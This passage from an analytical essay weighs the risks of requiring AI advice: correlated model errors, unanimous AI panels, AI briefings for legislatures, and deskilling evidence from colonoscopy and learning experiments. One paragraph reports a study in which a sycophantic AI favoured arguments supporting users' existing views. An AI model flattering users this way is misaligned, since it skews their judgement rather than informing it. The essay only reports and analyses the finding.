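If both firms use the algorithm and it ranks the candidate last, neither firm hires her. If they use separate rankings, the second firm can correct the first firm's mistake. Yet each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If the rival uses a recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring her from 44 to 47.5 percent. If the rival uses the algorithm, switching raises that chance from 42.25 to 42.5 percent. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm, and each has a 42.5 percent chance of hiring her instead of the 44 percent it would have if both kept their recruiters. A law requiring both to follow the algorithm would make that result permanent.

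In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that when firms freely choose their sources of advice, the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one they settle on. They call this reassuring. The result does rule out a collapse, but losing half of the possible value would still be serious.

The guarantee holds only if a source is more likely to rank any two applicants correctly than to reverse them, and it weakens as advice becomes more biased. The proof also assumes that each firm can switch to a source that would serve it better. Firms required to use the same tool can't switch, so the guarantee doesn't protect them if that tool is a bad choice.

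### Rival models, similar mistakes

Letting people consult different models is only a limited remedy, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and design. Some of the agreement among accurate models could come from faulty answer keys, because two models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong. If the pattern is real, though, each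 model will become a more reliable adviser as models improve, but consulting a second one will help less.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. With 20 firms ranking at random, almost every applicant would get an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got none. The models may have been right to reject some of these applicants, because all the firms were filling the same job, and 20 firms with perfect judgment would interview the same quarter and reject everyone else. The harm falls on good applicants whom the models misjudge in the same way, because the other firms are likely to reject them too.

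Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, averaging the estimates of three equally accurate models with that correlation would cut their squared error by only 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if their errors were independent.

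The way Spiro measured error exaggerates how many mistakes the models share. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief, because both would be off by the same 50 points each time. But all three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", which is a shared bias.

People may not yet have absorbed these errors. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Over the following months, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but only about as much as one would expect from people learning the truth. The test was weak, with only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than these models were and had no duty to consult them, so they are probably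 among the people least likely to copy an AI's mistakes.

### Panels of AI advisers

A rule could require people to consult several AIs. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested the effect of consulting several AIs with 348 people in Japan. Participants predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70 percent of the time, and then gave a final answer. They had to identify the facts each AI relied on before continuing, so the experiment resembled a requirement to consult.

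People were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, average accuracy was 73.7 percent with three AIs and 70.6 percent with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68 percent with three and 64 percent with one. The number of AIs made no clear difference in the reoffending task. Accuracy with five AIs was not significantly higher than with one in any task.

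Whether the AIs agreed had a large effect on what people accepted. These figures are for people who saw three AIs and whose first answer differed from the majority's:

| Task | Right advice accepted, AIs unanimous | Right advice accepted, AIs split | Wrong advice accepted, AIs unanimous | Wrong advice accepted, AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
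| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

A unanimous panel of AIs led people to accept larger shares of both right advice (*r*) and wrong advice (*w*). With five AIs, a single dissenter made people less likely to side with the majority on reoffending and dating, but they still improved on their first answers. When the panel split 3–2, they didn't improve significantly, and some participants said disagreement confused them.

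Following a unanimous panel is sensible if its members err independently. Three independent AIs that are each right 80 percent of the time will all agree on 52 percent of yes-or-no questions, and will be right 98.5 percent of the time when they agree. But if they answer as one AI on half of the questions, they will agree 76 percent of the time and be right in only 86 percent of those cases. People see the same unanimous panel in both situations. The AIs in the experiment were simple statistical models that the researchers chose partly because their answers varied, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Commercial models may agree more often and deserve less trust when they do.

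People can also read too much into disagreement. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel of independent AIs will split with at least two on each side. If 20 AIs are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet the panel splits in about 61 percent of cases. A narrow majority is still less reliable than a wide one. With 14 AIs that are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8–6. A rule that requires showing people several AI opinions should therefore also require telling them how reliable a majority of that size has been.

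### The case for shared facts

Optimists reply that much disagreement is needless because people are arguing from different or mistaken facts. If an AI corrects the facts and leaves the judgement to each member, the group can become more accurate without its members losing their independence. The philosopher David Estlund makes the related point in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that a common influence does not by itself prove that voters' errors are dependent.

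Suppose an AI briefing raises the accuracy of each member of the nine-member board from 65 to 75 percent without telling them how to vote. If their errors stay independent, the majority is right 95.1 percent of the time, up from 82.8. If the briefing misleads the board one time in ten, and each member is right only 45 percent of the time in those cases, the majority is still right 89.4 percent of the time overall. The board would do better without the briefing only if it were misleading in more than about 21 percent of cases.

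The best evidence for this view comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 kinds, including investments, forecasts and support for public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI flattered them and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported their initial view than one that didn't. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the AI than if they hadn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the opposite.

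On questions with a right answer, talking to the AI also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. People converged more when the AI stated more objective facts, which suggests that they were learning from it, not just deferring to it. This is good evidence against the fear that AI advisers will make people disagree more.

It is weaker evidence that groups will decide better, because participants decided alone and nobody combined their answers into a vote. Fügener and colleagues also found that crowds did worse, and they blamed convergence. Both results can be true, because people can move closer to the truth on average while becoming more likely to make the same mistakes. An AI that supplies facts and arguments on both sides should do less of this damage than one that supplies an answer, but a false fact in a shared briefing will still mislead the whole group.

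### AI advisers for legislatures

*Machine Advisors* (Špecián 2024) proposes that language models replace human experts as advisers to democratic assemblies. Members would consult the models, then debate and vote as they do now. Few legislators have their own team of experts, so most rely on reports and hearings meant for everyone, or on lobbyists. With an AI, each member could ask their own questions at any time and form a view before hearing what colleagues think. Špecián expects this to make members more independent. Špecián also expects debate to expose many of the AI's mistakes, and most of the remaining mistakes to be random and cancel out in the vote.

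The last step is doubtful. If 300 members ask the same model about the same bill, many will probably get the same mistake, and a majority vote can't remove an error that most voters share. Debate offers better protection, because one member who knows the subject can correct the rest. But that requires some members to know things that the AI got wrong, and Fügener and colleagues found that AI advice eroded this kind of knowledge.

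Špecián also suggests having several independent models check each other, on the theory that they will agree only on true answers. This should catch random inventions but will miss errors that the models learned from the same sources, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that there are many such errors. Shared errors also weaken Shulman's hope that voters could trust an answer if AIs built by rival parties agreed on it.

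A better safeguard is to require a dissenting opinion. Špecián takes this idea from the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who wants expert committees to publish dissents alongside their recommendations. One AI could recommend a bill, and another could set out the strongest case against it, including any assumptions about what the bill should achieve. The models' errors don't need to be independent, because the second model is assigned to find weaknesses even if it would have recommended the same bill. Rival advisers would also make it harder for a party or company to control what members read.

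An AI required to dissent will object to good advice as well as bad. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people who saw a split panel accepted much less of both the wrong advice and the right advice. Legislators might also learn to ignore objections that appear on every bill. Each dissent should therefore include the AI's estimate of how strong its case is, and the assembly should record which objections later proved correct.

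The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion among AI forecasters improved accuracy in groups made up of different models, but not in groups of copies of the same model. Giving each AI different evidence also prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. A parliament could similarly have each committee member study a different part of the evidence with a different AI before they meet.

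A legislature that wanted to require AI advice could combine these measures. Members would record a provisional vote, read a forecast and a dissent from different models, debate, and then vote again. Comparing the two votes would show how far the AI had moved them. But party discipline would limit the benefit. If 160 of 300 members vote as their leaders tell them, the assembly has far fewer than 300 independent judgements to protect, and the advice those leaders receive matters more than the advice given to everyone else.

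## Whether required use wears away skill

People can correct an AI's mistakes only if they still have knowledge the AI lacks, whether they share it with a group or work alone. A doctor or judge who can no longer assess a case unaided can't catch the AI's errors or carry on when it stops working. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), computer scientist Catherine Menon gives cyber-attacks as one way a hospital could suddenly lose its AI.

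Loss of skill is more serious when everyone has to use AI. If only some doctors in a hospital use it, the others stay in practice and can take over when it fails. Comparing the two groups also shows how much the AI helps. If every doctor has to use it, nobody stays in practice to take over, and a general decline in skill is hard to notice because there is no group to compare against.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

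The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

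Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors saw its advice on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI.

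The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients in 795 unaided procedures before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent in 648 unaided procedures afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

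However, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. If doctors were missing more growths, they were probably missing the less dangerous ones, but the study was too small to rule out a change in rarer, more serious findings.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 percent. The AI seems to have raised the rate by about 3 percentage points compared with unaided work in the same months, but the rate was still about 3 points lower than in unaided work before the AI arrived, a gap that chance could explain. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials of these systems may have exaggerated their benefits, because the doctors working without AI in the comparison groups may already have lost some skill.

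### Other explanations for the drop

The researchers did not randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were rushed or tired.

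The results on AI days give this explanation some support. A heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would lower detection throughout the second period, and the rate was below 28.4 percent both with and without AI. But doctors who had become less attentive might also do worse with AI than they once did without it, so the figures are consistent with both explanations.

Chance may also have made the drop look larger than it was. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest before AI. If those centres had had an unusually good three months, their rates would have fallen anyway.

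Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The distinction matters for policy because a doctor can correct a bad habit much faster than they can relearn a skill, though it makes little difference to a patient whose adenoma the doctor missed.

In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". When AI reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort on watching each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what a growth is. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The argument is plausible, but the Polish study didn't measure whether doctors got better at anything else.

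In a second letter in the exchange, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when they had AI, which suggests that the doctors were waiting for its markings instead of searching. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

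| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Six of the 13 doctors finished with a lower rate than they started with, five with a higher rate and two with about the same.

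Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary. That would be reassuring if a hospital later stopped using the AI, but less so if it required doctors to use it permanently.

The Norwegian result is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 points, close to the Polish figure. The less experienced doctors took part for well over a year, long enough to improve for other reasons, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The study also left out the smallest polyps, which AI is best at finding and which doctors might most easily stop looking for.

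A Japanese hospital had more encouraging results. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years in which the hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved even without AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Some of that improvement could have come from three years of ordinary practice, since there was no comparison group of doctors who worked entirely without AI.

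Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors in the Japanese study found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answers that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it, and that these tumours averaged 2 centimetres across, so the difference probably came from the patients. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a steady adenoma detection rate means doctors have kept the skill that matters most.

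Trainees may even benefit from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

Together, these studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill among colonoscopists is unlikely, but a modest loss during continued use is still possible. None of them randomly assigned some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it throughout.

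### Taking AI away in experiments

Laboratory experiments can make that random assignment. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and it would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

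| Task | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment used a pretest without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

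Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. Participants with AI had less practice, though, and they may have become less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than before. They tested people immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would last until the next day or build up over years of use.

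#### Learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Shen and Tamkin (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar set of programming tools, as fast as they could and within 35 minutes. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* (2026) reports average scores of 50 percent for those who had used AI and 67 percent for the others. The group with AI was not significantly faster.

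The gap between programmers with and without AI was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs most to supervise an AI. Those without AI probably learned it by making and fixing mistakes. The gap reflects "never-skilling" rather than deskilling, because the programmers had no previous knowledge of the tools to lose.

AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Immediately afterward, the students took a test without AI. Those who had been randomly chosen to be allowed AI earlier scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

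How people use AI may explain much of the difference. Most students in that experiment asked it to explain things, and those who had it write for them lost their advantage within a week. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, those who only asked about concepts averaged 65 percent on the quiz, compared with 39 percent for those who had AI write everything. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who asked for hints did about as well later as people who had never had AI, and those who asked for answers did worse. But participants chose these approaches themselves, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes, so those who asked for explanations may just have been more eager to learn.

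The students also knew a test was coming and their pay depended on it, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers were told to hurry. People required to use AI at work are usually in a situation more like the programmers'. For example, a Nevada referee with five minutes to review a draft ruling has little reason to ask the AI to explain unemployment law.

Such a referee may also struggle to explain the ruling later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 22 of 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code just after the session, compared with 14 of the 29 who had used AI.

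Required use may harm the skills of established professionals less than those of beginners. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026), in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. A rule requiring AI use could therefore leave today's staff almost as capable as before while their successors never reach the same level.

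### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Supporters of required use can reply that people have always given up skills when machines took over the work. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures quickly in their heads, and their clients are no worse off. If an AI finds more adenomas than a doctor does, the doctor's unaided detection rate may not matter much.

A rough calculation shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose doctors who have never used AI find adenomas in 28 patients out of 100. With AI they find them in 33, but their rate without it drops to 22. If the AI is unavailable for a share *f* of patients, doctors find adenomas in 33 − 11*f* patients out of 100. That is more than 28 as long as *f* is below about 45 percent, so patients would be better off on average even if the AI were down one day in three.

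The result depends on AI raising detection above what doctors achieved before they used it. In the Polish figures it didn't, and if AI caused that drop, patients were worse off even on days when the AI was working. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen. In the model, workers gain skill through effort and lose it at a steady rate, and AI assistance reduces the effort they choose to make. More assistance can lower long-run output even if the AI never makes a mistake, because the work still depends partly on the worker's skill.

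The reply is most convincing when the machine is almost always available and people can catch its errors without the fading skill. A calculator meets both conditions. It is cheap to replace, and an accountant whose books don't balance knows that something is wrong. A hospital could let doctors lose the ability to estimate a blood value by eye if a laboratory measures it anyway.

The reply is much less convincing in the case of a judge assessing whether a defendant is dangerous. If the judge jails someone on wrong advice, no later event reveals the mistake, so the judge's own ability to assess the case is one of the few safeguards. The reply also fails for skills that people need in order to learn other skills. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which a student must understand before learning algebra, even though a calculator can handle them.

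A skill is also harder to recover when a whole profession loses it than when one person does. Suppose doctors work for 30 years and retire at a steady rate. If nobody trained after a rule takes effect learns to work unaided, half of the profession will lack the skill after 15 years, and the doctors who could teach it will be in the second half of their careers. Froomkin and colleagues fear that this kind of loss could leave the medical profession with no independent expertise.

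### Keeping people in practice

Airline pilots are the usual model for maintaining skill at a task that a machine normally does. Autopilots do most of the flying, and in their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his colleagues cite research suggesting that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Airlines still use autopilots, but pilots train in simulators, where they can practise handling equipment failures safely. They can also fly by hand on real flights when conditions are good and a second pilot is watching.

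Practising without automated help works well for pilots because they can see at once whether the aircraft is on course. Hospitals could give doctors similar practice with recorded colonoscopies in which experts have already marked every growth. This would be harder for courts, because judges practising on old bail cases could learn what happened only to defendants who had been released.

A rule that requires people to use AI could also require them to practise without it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule work or simulation with the AI switched off, and to track doctors' performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend sessions without AI and formal tests of competence for trainees. Neither letter tests the measures it proposes. Having people record their own answer before seeing the AI's would also give them practice on every case.

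Periodic tests are better at revealing lost skill than at preventing it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers who practised on a website that didn't enforce limits on AI. Its results suggest that qualifying for contests that ban AI separates people who use AI to practise from people who let it practise for them. The study didn't randomly assign anyone to face such a test, so it can't show whether expecting one makes people practise more.

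A test also has to include enough cases. If a doctor's true detection rate is 25 percent, chance can move the result of 100 unaided colonoscopies by more than 8 points in either direction, so a hospital couldn't reliably detect a 6-point decline in one doctor. Giving all doctors the same set of recordings would make the comparison fairer, because no doctor would have easier patients.

The third option is to keep AI out of a share of real cases, which the Polish and Japanese hospitals were both already doing. The Polish doctors' unaided detection fell even though they worked without AI in 47 percent of the procedures in the second period. The Japanese doctors worked without AI about half of the time, and their unaided detection did not fall. Regular unaided work therefore doesn't guarantee that doctors will keep their skill, and these studies can't show how much worse the doctors would have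 done without that practice.

Reserving cases means that some people miss out on good advice. If AI helps doctors find adenomas in 5 more patients out of 100, leaving it out of a tenth of colonoscopies means missing them in one more patient out of every 200. But the reserved cases give the hospital a comparison group. It would need about 800 unaided procedures before a fall in skill and 800 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the unaided detection rate from 28 to 22 percent. A hospital that performs 4,000 colonoscopies a year and leaves AI out of a tenth of them would take two years to collect each set.

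Courts could also reserve some cases for judges to decide unaided, as Dane County did in its trial. A court that required judges to consult a tool could withhold it in a random tenth of cases, which would give judges regular practice. This would also show whether their unaided decisions were becoming more like the tool's recommendations, although a judge who agrees with the tool more often has not necessarily become less skilled.
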